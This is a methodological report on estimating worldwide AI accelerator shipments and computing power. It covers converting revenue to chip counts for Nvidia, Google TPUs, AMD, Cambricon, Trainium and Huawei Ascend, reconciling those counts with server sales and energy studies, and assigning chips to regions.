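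Nvidia's quarter ran from late October to late January, whereas Epoch AI's database uses calendar quarters. The database lists about 201,000 B200s for October to December 2024. Two-thirds of Nvidia's quarter falls in that period, and two-thirds of the range above is 175,000 to 220,000, so the database agrees with the hand calculation. Epoch AI assumes that chips ship at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. Blackwell sales were rising fast, so more of the chips probably shipped in January than this assumes. The figure for late 2024 is therefore likely to be somewhat high, but the cumulative total isn't affected.

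### Complete servers in Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, so the revenue from those sales also covers ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and cases. Dividing that revenue by the price of a bare GPU overestimates the number of chips.

SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that an H100 server cost about $270,000, or 38% more than the $195,000 for its eight GPUs. If Nvidia had sold every H100 in such a server, dividing its revenue by the price of a bare chip would have overcounted the chips by up to 38%. But Nvidia's own servers made up only about 20% of its data-centre revenue, according to one 2023 article. Parts other than the GPUs account for about 28% of such a server's price, so they would have made up only 5 or 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Some of those parts are networking equipment, which Nvidia leaves out of compute revenue anyway.

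Blackwell is a bigger problem because most of its chips go into NVL72 racks. Nvidia said that by April 2025 the hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 of these racks a week. Epoch AI estimates that at $2 million to $3 million of revenue per rack, this comes to between $26 billion and $39 billion a quarter, compared with $41 billion for Nvidia's entire data-centre business in the next quarter. Because racks bring in so much of the revenue, the estimator has to start from the price of a rack and subtract the part that isn't compute revenue.

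SemiAnalysis puts the price of a GB200 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 for each of its 72 GPUs. The bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Both prices include the switches and cables that link the GPUs, which Nvidia books as networking. Subtracting the full 18% for networking leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per GPU on SemiAnalysis's figures and about $30,000 on HSBC's. Server makers also buy some components from other suppliers, so part of the rack price never reaches Nvidia.

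Epoch AI first estimated a price of $35,000 to $40,000 per Blackwell chip, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it describes as "somewhat unprincipled". HSBC's figure, after subtracting networking, is below even the wider range. At $30,000 a chip, the $11 billion would have bought about 370,000 Blackwells, compared with 260,000 to 330,000 using Epoch AI's wider range. A price range set too high would help explain why Epoch AI's model later produced a lower Blackwell total than Nvidia's own.

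The opposite mistake is to use the buyer's price. Analysts generally put Blackwell chips at $40,000 to $50,000 each, according to Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom's AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare* (2026). That is close to SemiAnalysis's rack price divided by 72, so it probably includes networking and other parts. Dividing the same $11 billion by this price gives 220,000 to 275,000 chips. The chip costs in Epoch AI's database can mislead in the same way, because they are what final customers pay and are meant for adding up spending.

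Price is the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of Nvidia's chip numbers, except in quarters when one generation is replacing another. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the third quarter of 2024 is 676,000 to 930,000 H100s and H200s, with the top 1.38 times the bottom. Most of that width comes from the price range for that year, whose top is 1.28 times its bottom.

### Google's TPU: a price built from cost

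Epoch AI uses Broadcom's accounts to estimate Google's spending on TPUs. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives said that about 65 to 70% of this, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion, came from custom AI chips and the rest from networking. The other large customer for custom chips was Meta, which spent $987 million with Broadcom that year. Meta disclosed this figure only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

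For 2025, Epoch AI takes 65% of $20 billion, assumes that Google accounted for about 90% of it, and gets about $12 billion. As a check, it notes that Google's total capital spending rose by about 75% that year. If Google's payments to Broadcom had grown at the same rate, they would have reached $12 billion to $13 billion.

Epoch AI then needs a price per TPU, which Broadcom doesn't publish. It adds up the cost of the processor dies, the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging, and the power supply, circuit board and testing. Then it applies Broadcom's margin:

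price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin).

With a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI's plausible range for the margin is 50 to 65%, which implies a price of $2,000 to about $2,860 for the same chip. The evidence for that range is mostly indirect. Tan pushed back in early 2026 when an analyst suggested 45 to 50%, and the bank UBS has estimated 55%.

Uncertainty about the margin affects the estimated price more than uncertainty about the production cost. For the TPUv7, Epoch AI's cost range is $4,600 to $5,500, a spread of 20%, while the range of margins alone changes the price by 43%. The last column of this table shows the median price divided by the chip's H100-equivalents.

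| TPU version | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price | Median price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | $13,600 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | $12,900 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | $4,400 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | $5,100 |

Other estimates of the v7's price range from a semiconductor research firm's $8,000 to an analyst's $13,000. Mint reports that UBS estimates $10,500 to $15,000 for TPUs in general.

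For computing power, the split among versions matters even more than the price. A billion dollars buys about 370,000 v5e chips, or 74,000 H100-equivalents, but only 244,000 v6e chips, or 226,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has little direct evidence of the split. It relies on the dates when Google announced each version and on conversations with people who know the product, who say that production switches quickly from one version to the next. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its model to make these switches faster and lowered its range for Broadcom's margin. These changes raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

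An outside count gives some support to the 2025 figures. *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, puts TPU shipments that year at about 2.4 million. Dividing $12 billion by that number gives an average of $5,000 per chip, between the median prices of the v6e and the v5p. This fits Epoch AI's model, which has those two versions in production for most of the year and the v7 arriving late. The article doesn't explain where the 2.4 million comes from, and it is mainly about a 2028 forecast by the bank Mizuho that is five times as high as the bank's own model.

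### How TPU sales changed in 2026

Broadcom's revenue became harder to interpret in 2026. Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook Google as Broadcom's largest customer in the quarter from May to July. Broadcom then had six customers for custom chips and had started shipping OpenAI's Jalapeño. Its AI chip revenue for the quarter was $16.7 billion, and custom chips made up 73% of that, or about $12.2 billion.

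Those figures allow a check on Epoch AI's newest TPU estimate. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. It appeared on 4 November, probably before Broadcom had reported on August to October, so its "third quarter" is likely the one Toyo Keizai describes. If all $12.2 billion came from those TPUs, their average price would be about $15,200, which is a ceiling because some of the money came from other chips. At Epoch AI's median price of $12,000 for the v7, the TPUs would account for $9.6 billion, or 79% of the total. The estimate is plausible at either price, but the check can't show how much of the remaining $2.6 billion came from other customers' chips and how much from a higher TPU price.

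Sales to outside buyers make the price even less certain. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* describes Broadcom selling Anthropic about 400,000 TPUv7s for about $10 billion. That is $25,000 a chip, about twice Epoch AI's median price to Google. The sale may include more than the bare chips, which is the same difficulty that Nvidia's racks raise. Either way, dividing Anthropic's payments by the $12,000 Google price would count about twice as many chips as Broadcom sold. Estimators now need to split TPU revenue by buyer before splitting it by version.

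Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* reports that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, has joined Broadcom as a design partner for the eighth generation of TPUs. A count based on Broadcom's revenue will miss any TPUs that Google buys through MediaTek.

### AMD: guessing the AI share

For AMD, the estimator has to estimate how much of the data-centre revenue comes from AI chips, which AMD sells under the name Instinct. AMD said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that its main AI chip line, the MI300 series, passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI used these figures to interpolate the other quarters, with the AI share rising from about 30% of data-centre revenue at the start of the year to 47% at the end.

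There is no such total for 2025. Epoch AI estimates the AI share at 25 to 40% in the second quarter, when US export rules had stopped sales of AMD's chip for China and demand for the new MI325X was weak. For the third quarter, when the stronger MI350 series arrived, its methodology gives 40 to 53% in a table and 35 to 50% in the text beside it. AMD's remarks are consistent with either range.

AMD's data-centre revenue in the third quarter was $4.34 billion, and Epoch AI's price range for the MI350X is $22,000 to $25,000. If we assume for simplicity that every chip was an MI350X, the lowest share in the table and the highest price give 69,000 chips, and the highest share and the lowest price give 105,000. The uncertainty about the share changes the result by about a third, and the uncertainty about the price changes it by 14%.

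In 2024, by contrast, AMD had disclosed the year's revenue, but the price of its main chip, the MI300X, could have been anything from $10,000 to $15,000. Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000 per chip. The price of an older model, the MI300A, has an unusually good source. AMD supplied about 44,500 of them for El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, and Epoch AI used the cost of the machine to work out a price of $6,000 to $7,500 per chip.

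### Cambricon: working backwards from units

Epoch AI can run the formula in reverse for Cambricon because the company's annual report gives the number of chips it sold, which was 117,436 in 2025. That total includes the small, cheap chips Cambricon makes for devices, so Epoch AI has to separate them from its data-centre chip, the Siyuan 590.

Epoch AI uses 2024 figures to estimate how many of the chips Cambricon sold in 2025 were Siyuan 590s and how many were device chips. Cambricon's stated growth rates imply that it made about 25,000 chips in 2024 and sold about 38,900. Epoch AI assumes that the 25,000 were all Siyuan 590s and that the other 13,900 were device chips. Device chips brought in 6.54 million yuan that year, or about 470 yuan each. At that price, the 3.39 million yuan they brought in during 2025 came from about 7,200 chips. Subtracting these from total 2025 sales leaves about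 110,000 Siyuan 590s. Dividing Cambricon's data-centre revenue by that number gives an average price of about 58,800 yuan, or $8,500.

The assumption about 2024 is uncertain, because both totals cover every product and some of the 25,000 chips could have been device chips. But independent estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s support it, and the 2025 result doesn't depend on it much. Doubling the number of device chips would lower the count of Siyuan 590s by less than 7%.

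The speed of the Siyuan 590 is a larger source of uncertainty. Epoch AI uses a press figure of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes the chip equivalent to 0.26 of an H100. Other reports give 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Speed usually doubles when the number of bits is halved, which would make the chip equivalent to about 0.35 of an H100. Cambricon's 2025 sales were therefore equal to either 29,000 or 38,000 H100s, depending on the speed used, even though the number of chips sold is about as well known as any in the market.

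### Amazon and Huawei: no revenue to divide

Epoch AI bases its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 on Amazon's statement in February 2026 that 1.4 million of the chips had "landed". That could mean the chips had arrived or that they were running, and the figure may be for February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI still uses 1.4 million as its estimate for the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10%. It knows much less about when the chips arrived, and uses a SemiAnalysis chart to help divide them among the quarters.

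For Huawei's Ascend chips, Epoch AI compares unit counts from outside analysts. They disagree most about the split between the older 910B and the newer 910C, which counts for more than twice as many H100-equivalents. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the 910C, while the research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, SemiAnalysis's figures come to about 560,000 H100-equivalents and Bernstein's to about 390,000. The US Commerce Department estimated just 200,000 Ascends in all, though it may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis because that firm's analysis is much more detailed, so Epoch AI's figure depends heavily on one firm.

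### The latest totals

Epoch AI publishes quarterly 90% intervals for most chips. The table gives its latest estimates and the best available indication of their error. The AMD range comes from the calculation above.

| Chip family | Period | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | To October 2025 | 4.3 million chips | −15% to +18% for a single quarter |
| Nvidia Blackwell | To October 2025 | 2.54 million chips | At least 13% either way from price alone |
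| Google TPU | Third quarter of 2026 | About 800,000 chips; 2 million H100-equivalents | −40% to +49% for one version in a 2024 quarter |
| Amazon Trainium2 | To the end of 2025 | 1.4 million chips | About 10% |
| AMD Instinct | Third quarter of 2025 | 69,000–105,000 chips | Not a 90% interval |
| Huawei Ascend | 2025 | About 800,000 chips; 530,000 H100-equivalents | 450,000–620,000 H100-equivalents |
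| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 2025 | 110,000 chips | None published |

Epoch AI has said it is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Trainium, but that judgement seems to predate Amazon's disclosure. Among the large chip families, the TPU estimates now look the weakest, because the TPU's price, the split among versions and the buyers' shares are all uncertain, and the known errors in one don't cancel those in another.

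Epoch AI estimates that, across the chip families it covers, designers sold the equivalent of more than 10 million H100s in 2025 and about 20 million in all. It believes the chips it leaves out, such as Meta's and Microsoft's own designs and those of start-ups, make up less than 10% of the world's stock. The cumulative figure was out of date by the autumn of 2026, when Broadcom's TPU shipments in one quarter equalled about a fifth of all the covered designers' 2025 sales.

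## Combining chip shipments with server sales

Estimates based on revenue give a number of chips and, from the chips' speeds, an amount of computing power, but they give little information about who bought the chips or what kind of machine they went into. Research firms sort server sales by buyer, region and type of machine, but server counts don't measure speed. Estimators therefore combine the two. In mid-2025, for example, DIGITIMES expected North America's large cloud companies to buy 70% of that year's high-end AI servers. An estimator could apply that share to a chip total to estimate how many of the chips went to those companies.

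Before combining chip shipments with server sales, the estimator has to check that both figures cover the same products, use the same unit, refer to the same period and count sales at the same stage of the supply chain. For example, IDC's GPU class includes machines with small graphics cards that Epoch AI leaves out of its chip count. Nvidia often sells through server makers and other distributors, according to Epoch AI's work on chip ownership, so a list of its biggest direct customers doesn't show who owns the chips. A mismatch on any of these points can cause a larger error than the uncertainty in the chip count.

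### Chips per server

One million GPUs would fill 125,000 eight-GPU servers, 250,000 four-GPU nodes or about 13,900 NVL72 cabinets. Real shipments mix these sizes, so the estimator needs the share of chips that goes into each:

servers = chips × (share in twos ÷ 2 + share in fours ÷ 4 + share in eights ÷ 8).

Dividing chip shipments among server sizes requires each size's share of chips, but research firms often publish shares of servers instead. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, gives a 2024 split for GPUs older than Blackwell of 27% in two-GPU servers, about 36% in four-GPU servers and 37% in eight-GPU servers. If those are shares of GPUs, a million GPUs fill about 271,000 servers. If they are shares of servers, the average server holds 4.9 GPUs and a million GPUs fill about 202,000. The report's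 description fits either reading, but the first gives a third more servers.

Custom chips such as TPUs need a separate estimate of chips per server. Smith and colleagues assume an average of six up to 2025 and five from 2026, as four-chip designs become more common.

### One million servers in chips

DIGITIMES forecast just over one million high-end servers for 2025. They would hold about 4 million chips at four per server, or 8 million at eight. Checking this range requires a count of physical chips for the same year. Epoch AI's 2025 total of more than 10 million is in H100-equivalents, so it can't be used directly, but the estimates for each chip designer allow a rough count.

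| Chips | Millions in 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell, January to October | 2.3 | 2.54 million to October, less 0.2 million from 2024 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200, January to October | 0.7 | 4.3 million to October, less about 3.6 million from earlier years |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.4 | $4.6 billion at about $11,400 each |
| Nvidia, November and December | 0.8 | Revenue growth |
| Google TPU | 2.4 | The Wallstreetcn figure |
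| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.1 | 1.4 million by year end, less about 0.3 million from 2024 |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.8 | Analysts' counts |
| AMD Instinct | 0.3 | Third-quarter range extended to the full year |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.1 | Annual report |
| Total | about 8.9 | |

The fourth row is the least direct estimate. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026 was 75% higher than a year earlier. Blackwell's $11 billion was about a third of revenue in the earlier quarter, so revenue in the later quarter was roughly $58 billion. About 80 to 85% of that would be compute revenue, or about 1.2 million chips at $41,000 each. Two-thirds of the quarter falls in November and December. The AMD row is a guess, but the figure is small.

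Nearly 9 million chips would not fit into one million servers, even with eight chips in each. The June forecast probably used a narrower category of server than DIGITIMES's later figures, which imply about 1.52 million high-end servers for 2025, or just under six chips per server. That average is plausible for a mix of four-chip and eight-chip servers, and it is close to the six to seven chips per server that DIGITIMES's chip and server figures give for 2026. Multiplying the June forecast by four chips per server would have missed more than half of the chips.

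The chip and server estimates disagree about how many machines there were but nearly agree about who bought them, which is a good reason to take the total from chip shipments and only the buyers' shares from server sales. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for over 55% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which would be about 2.3 million of the 4.2 million Nvidia chips in the table. Adding all the TPUs and Trainiums brings these companies to 5.8 million chips, and adding most of AMD's chips would bring them to about 6 million. That is roughly two-thirds of the total, compared with DIGITIMES's figure of 70% of servers.

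Epoch AI sets the hyperscalers' share of chips slightly above their share of revenue because they pay less per chip than other customers. If they paid a hypothetical 10% less and supplied half of the revenue, they would receive about 53% of the chips. Estimates for individual companies are less reliable than the estimate for the group. Omdia estimated in late 2024 that Meta had bought 224,000 H100s and H200s that year, while Meta had said in January that it planned to buy 340,000. Meta never confirmed whether it bought that many.

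### Money that appears twice

A server's price includes the price of its chips. Suppose Nvidia sells eight H100s to a server maker for $195,000, SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimate, and the server maker sells the finished machine for $270,000. The GPUs make up about 72% of that price. Adding the two companies' revenue counts the GPUs twice and gives $465,000 for a $270,000 machine.

Adding market totals can easily cause the same double counting. IDC's releases imply that GPU servers brought in about $68 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue for May to July was $41 billion. Adding the two to estimate AI hardware spending gives $109 billion, but much of the $41 billion was already included in the $68 billion. The rest of the $41 billion came mostly from the networking equipment that connects servers to one another, and there is no separate public figure for it.

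In the second quarter of 2025, the chips in IDC's GPU servers seem to have been worth closer to half of the servers' price than to 72%. Taking 72% of server revenue would value the chips at $49 billion, but Nvidia's compute revenue in its nearest quarter was only about $34 billion, and AMD's entire data-centre business brought in about $4 billion a quarter that year. At $37,000 a chip, $49 billion is equivalent to 1.3 million Nvidia chips, compared with 0.9 million for $34 billion.

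The gap has several likely causes. IDC's class includes cheaper machines with small accelerators, Nvidia books part of an NVL72's price as networking, and servers sold in the spring contain chips that Nvidia sold earlier, when its revenue was lower. The 72% comes from one type of server in one year and should be used only for that type.

Double counting can happen with units as well as money. The free DIGITIMES page has separate charts of high-end servers by "L6" and by "L10" manufacturer. At assembly level 6, a factory has fitted the main board into its case, and at level 10 the server is complete and tested. One server can pass through these stages at different companies, so adding the two charts would count it twice. Rented chips can also be counted twice. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's own cloud service mostly runs on hardware that Nvidia has sold to other companies and rents back. Those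 chips are already in Nvidia's sales, so they should not be added again as Nvidia's own.

### Contract makers and brands

Cloud companies buy many of their servers directly from original design manufacturers (ODMs) such as Foxconn, which design and build products for other companies. IDC calls this channel "ODM Direct". Seminara and Fernandez estimate that its share of all server revenue fell from 64.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 50.2% a year later. The channel's revenue rose only from $60.3 billion to $61.5 billion. Dell's server revenue rose from $5.9 billion to $20.3 billion, which the IDC release attributes to record AI server orders, and Supermicro's more than doubled.

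A shift of this size can look like a change in demand. Revenue outside the direct channel grew 81%, from $33.8 billion to $61.1 billion, while the whole market grew 30%. An estimator who tracked only the branded makers, whose accounts are easier to read, would have greatly overstated the market's growth, and one who tracked only contract makers would have found growth of 2%. These figures cover all servers, with or without accelerators, so the split for AI servers alone may differ.

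When a contract maker builds a machine for Dell, it earns revenue from Dell, and Dell then earns revenue from the final buyer, so adding the two companies' revenue counts the machine twice. IDC avoids this by treating a contract maker as the seller only where it sells directly, but an estimator who works from company reports has to remove the overlap by hand.

### Delays between sale and use

Nvidia usually records revenue on delivery, often to a server maker that still has to build and test the machine. The server maker may store some chips or have to wait for other parts. Seminara and Fernandez report shortages of memory, ordinary processors and hard drives in early 2026, so some GPUs may well have waited for them. Once the servers are delivered, installation takes weeks or months, and longer if the building is late. Data centres take two to three years to become operational, according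 to *Energy demand from AI*, a web page on a 2025 study by the International Energy Agency. New designs can also cause delays, as when overheating in the first GB200 NVL72 cabinets led some buyers to postpone or cancel orders.

These delays matter because the market is growing so fast. If sales grow at a steady rate and every chip takes equally long to start work, the computing power in use today equals the total sold as of one delay ago. With annual growth of 2.5 times, the rate at which the computing power sold each quarter has grown since 2024,

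computing power in use ÷ computing power sold = 2.5^(−delay in years).

If chips go into use one month after they are sold, the computing power in use is 7% below the amount sold. The gap is 20% for a three-month delay and 37% for six months. The same gap appears when an estimator compares chips and servers from the same calendar quarter, because the servers contain chips from an earlier quarter. Shifting the chip series to account for the likely delay removes most of the error, but the delay is a guess and varies from buyer to buyer.

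A delay before servers enter use affects a count of machines much less than a total of computing power. Smith and colleagues estimate that US shipments of servers with accelerators grow by about 20% a year from 2024 to 2030. At that rate, a three-month delay changes the number in use by only 4%.

### How the energy studies join the data

Public studies of data-centre electricity use have had to solve most of these problems, because they need to know how many machines are running and how much power each one draws. The best example is the work of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which bought the research firms' data and published its method. The laboratory first treated AI servers in detail in its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), which Smith and colleagues updated in June 2026.

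1. Take the number of AI chips shipped each year from IDC's data on semiconductors, which gives just over 7 million for 2024, 73% of them GPUs.
2. Distribute them among server sizes, mainly with Omdia's counts of server models. Smith and colleagues count each node of an NVL72 as one server, and put 55% of Blackwell-class GPUs in four-GPU servers in 2024, 75% in 2026 and all of them in 2030.
3. Treat the resulting machines, over 1.5 million in 2024, as part of IDC's total for all servers, 5.9 million that year, and not as an addition to it.
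4. Add each year's shipments to the installed base and subtract the machines that have reached the end of an assumed five-year life. This gives 4.2 million servers with accelerators at the end of 2024, out of 30.9 million in all.
5. Multiply the machines of each type by their average power, then add the electricity for storage, networking and cooling.

Step 3 guards against counting AI servers twice, but it caused another problem in the 2024 report. That report fixed the total number of servers, so lowering the GPU forecast automatically raised the number of ordinary servers. Smith and colleagues dropped the fixed total. The 2024 report also assumed that every H100 went into an eight-GPU machine, and it left out the NVL72 because nobody was installing it yet.

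The IDC chip count in step 1 includes small accelerators such as Nvidia's A2 and L4, which Epoch AI's count excludes. 73% of 7 million is about 5.1 million GPUs, which appears to be the model's figure for the United States. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 come to about 3.9 million Nvidia chips for the whole world, of which nearly a million were H20s made for China. Multiplying IDC's count by the speed of an H100 would badly overstate the computing power.

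For the custom chips in the same total, IDC has only a worldwide figure, which it uses as the US figure. The model therefore places every TPU in the United States, although Google also rents out TPUs in the Netherlands, Taiwan and elsewhere. IDC told the laboratory that its forecasts for later years count high-end GPUs as equivalents of Nvidia's B300, the GPU in the GB300, rather than as physical chips, based on the number and size of their dies. This is partly why its forecast of shipments in 2030 fell by as much as half between editions while its revenue forecast rose.

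### From servers to electricity

Step 5 uses a simple average:

average power = operating power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of its maximum work that the server does over a year. The laboratory measured an eight-GPU H100 server with Brookhaven National Laboratory and combined the results with public benchmarks. It settled on an operating power of 70% of the manufacturer's rating and an idle power of 20%. For servers that train models, Smith and colleagues assume 80% utilisation, which gives an average of 60% of the rating. For inference they assume utilisation of only 20% by 2030, because owners install enough machines for the busiest hours, and the average falls to 30%.

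Some industry experts told the laboratory that idle power might reach 50% of a server's rated power where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly, while a hardware architect at a chip company supported 20%. If idle power and inference utilisation were both 30%, an inference server would average 42% of its rated power and use 40% more electricity.

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2030, up from 192 in 2024. They changed one group of assumptions at a time to see how much each group affected the estimate.

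| Change in assumptions | Electricity in 2030 (terawatt-hours) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15% fewer GPUs and custom chips | 578 | −10.8% |
| 15% more custom chips | 664 | +2.4% |
| Accelerators last four years, not five | 590 | −9.1% |
| Higher idle power and utilisation for inference | 782 | +20.6% |
| All low values together | 521 | −19.6% |
| All high values together | 843 | +29.9% |

Smith and colleagues get the full range, 521 to 843 terawatt-hours, or 9.5 to 15.3% of forecast US electricity use, by setting every assumption to its extreme at once, and they attach no probability to it. Changing the utilisation of inference servers affects the total more than any of the changes to the number of chips. A measured electricity total would therefore be a weak test of a chip count, because a moderate error in utilisation could hide a large error in the number of machines.

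The IEA does the same for the whole world, with less published detail. Its *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) names IDC as the source for both the stock of equipment and how owners operate it. The model's key input, according to the *Energy demand from AI* page, is near-term industry projections of server shipments. The IEA estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expects them to use about 945 TWh in 2030. Its cases for 2035 range from about 700 TWh, if AI spreads slowly and bottlenecks delay construction, to more than 1,700 TWh, if adoption is fast and supply chains hold up.

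The IEA and the Berkeley laboratory have similar estimates of US data centre electricity use in 2024. The IEA expects it to rise by 240 terawatt-hours, or 130%, between 2024 and 2030, which implies about 185 terawatt-hours in 2024. The laboratory's estimate is 192. But for 2030, Smith and colleagues put the IEA's US figure at roughly 430 terawatt-hours, a third below their own 649. They describe the two methods as broadly consistent and attribute the gap to different assumptions about server and accelerator shipments. The IEA published its projection in early 2025, and the laboratory used IDC data from late that year.

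The agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks because both studies rely on IDC, whose chip counts depend partly on the revenue method. According to Smith and colleagues, market analysts use reports from server makers, foundry supply and memory production, but they also divide estimated accelerator revenue by modelled average prices. An error in an assumed price can therefore pass from the chip count into the server count and the electricity total, and comparing the three would not reveal it.

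## Dividing the total among regions

Most estimators have more information than the Berkeley laboratory, which assigned every custom AI chip to the United States, but they have to decide what "in the United States" means. A chip can be invoiced to an address in one country, have its owner in another, be installed in a third and have its user in a fourth.

### Four meanings of "where"

In early November 2026 Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent, after US officials expressed concerns, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology. Suppose the lease had gone ahead, with the chips in Oracle's data centre in Batam, Indonesia, and the invoice addressed to an office in Singapore (both details are assumptions for the example). The same 100,000 chips would then belong to four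 countries:

| Meaning of "where" | Country |
|---|---|
| Billing address of the buyer | Singapore |
| Headquarters of the buyer | United States |
| Place of the server | Indonesia |
| Place of the user who rents it | China |

Electricity planners need to know where the servers are, but anyone comparing what Chinese and American developers can train needs to know where the companies using the servers are based. The two ways of dividing the total can give very different results because Chinese companies rent a good deal of computing power abroad.

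Company accounts give only billing addresses and headquarters, because sellers know who paid but often not where the machines went. Customs records and data centre surveys are a better guide to where servers are located. No public source directly records who uses the servers, so estimators infer this from leases and what is known about each site's tenants.

### What Nvidia reports by region

Nvidia used to divide its revenue by the customer's billing address. In autumn 2025 it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and restated earlier years the same way, so both breakdowns exist for one year's revenue. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, a page from a financial data service, has the older breakdown, and Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report for the year to January 2026, has the newer one.

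| Revenue, $ billion (share of total) | Year to January 2025, by billing address | Year to January 2025, by headquarters | Year to January 2026, by headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 (47%) | 77.5 (59%) | 149.6 (69%) |
| Taiwan | 20.6 (16%) | 23.6 (18%) | 42.3 (20%) |
| China, with Hong Kong | 17.1 (13%) | 25.0 (19%) | 19.7 (9%) |
| Singapore | 23.7 (18%) | In "other" | In "other" |
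| Other | 7.9 (6%) | 4.4 (3%) | 4.3 (2%) |

The US share rises by 12 percentage points and China's by six between the first two columns because the same sales are assigned by the customer's headquarters instead of its billing location. Counted by headquarters, countries outside the top three brought in $4.4 billion combined, so at least $19 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore came from companies headquartered in the United States, Taiwan or China.

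Epoch AI based its H20 estimate on the billing figure, a 13% share. The headquarters figure would have put H20 revenue near $20 billion for the year, well above the roughly $12 billion Reuters reported. The headquarters figure includes anything Chinese companies bought for use outside China, and both figures include gaming chips.

The gap grew the following year. Customers with Chinese headquarters spent $19.7 billion, while Nvidia's H20 sales were $4.6 billion in the spring of 2025 and then almost stopped because of the US licensing rule. That leaves roughly $15 billion for gaming chips, other products and hardware that Chinese companies put in foreign data centres. Nvidia doesn't publish how that amount is split. It would be badly wrong to treat the $19.7 billion as chips in China or the $4.6 billion as everything that Chinese companies bought.

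Taiwan's 20% consists largely of sales to server makers. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre revenue from customers with Taiwanese headquarters was for end customers based in the United States and Europe, but it doesn't give separate figures for the two. If all $42.3 billion of Taiwan's revenue were data-centre revenue and the whole 76% were for American companies, the US share of Nvidia's revenue would rise from 69% to 84%. The true share is lower because some of the end customers are European and because Taiwanese firms also buy gaming chips. The remaining 24%, at most about $10 billion, was for end customers elsewhere.

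American server makers create the same problem in the other direction, and Nvidia publishes no correction for them. Dell and Supermicro have US headquarters, so Nvidia counts their purchases as American even if they sell the finished machines in Europe or the Gulf. The amounts could be large, since one direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, or about $47.5 billion. That is more than all the Taiwanese customers together, so this customer must have its headquarters in the United States. Nvidia doesn't name it, and it could be a cloud company or a server maker, since Nvidia lists both among its direct customers. If it is a cloud company, most of the chips probably stayed with an American owner, but a server maker could have sold them to buyers in any country.

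These shares also go out of date quickly. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110% on the year before and more than half its data-centre revenue for the whole year to January. The US share by headquarters had just moved 10 points in one year. If January's percentages were off by five points, using them would assign about $5 billion of data-centre hardware a quarter to the wrong regions, enough to buy over 100,000 Blackwell chips.

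### A share of sales is not a share of computing power

Even if revenue were split correctly among regions, their shares of computing power would differ from their shares of revenue, because buyers in different regions buy different chips. This is clearest in China, where the main legal Nvidia chip in 2024 was the H20, which counts as 0.15 of an H100. The split of $100 billion of compute revenue below uses Epoch AI's prices for that year, about $12,200 for an H20 and $28,200 for an H100, and assumes for simplicity that all the other chips Nvidia sold were H100s.

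| | H20s for China | H100s for everyone else | H20 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13 billion | $87 billion | 13% |
| Chips | 1.07 million | 3.09 million | 26% |
| H100-equivalents | 160,000 | 3.09 million | 5% |

China's share is 13% measured in dollars, 26% in chips and 5% in computing power. A million dollars bought about 12 H100-equivalents when spent on H20s and about 35 when spent on H100s. Computing power per dollar, rather than price or speed alone, determines how far a region's share of computing power differs from its share of sales. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed much more than its memory, so the 5% figure understates the H20's value for running trained models.

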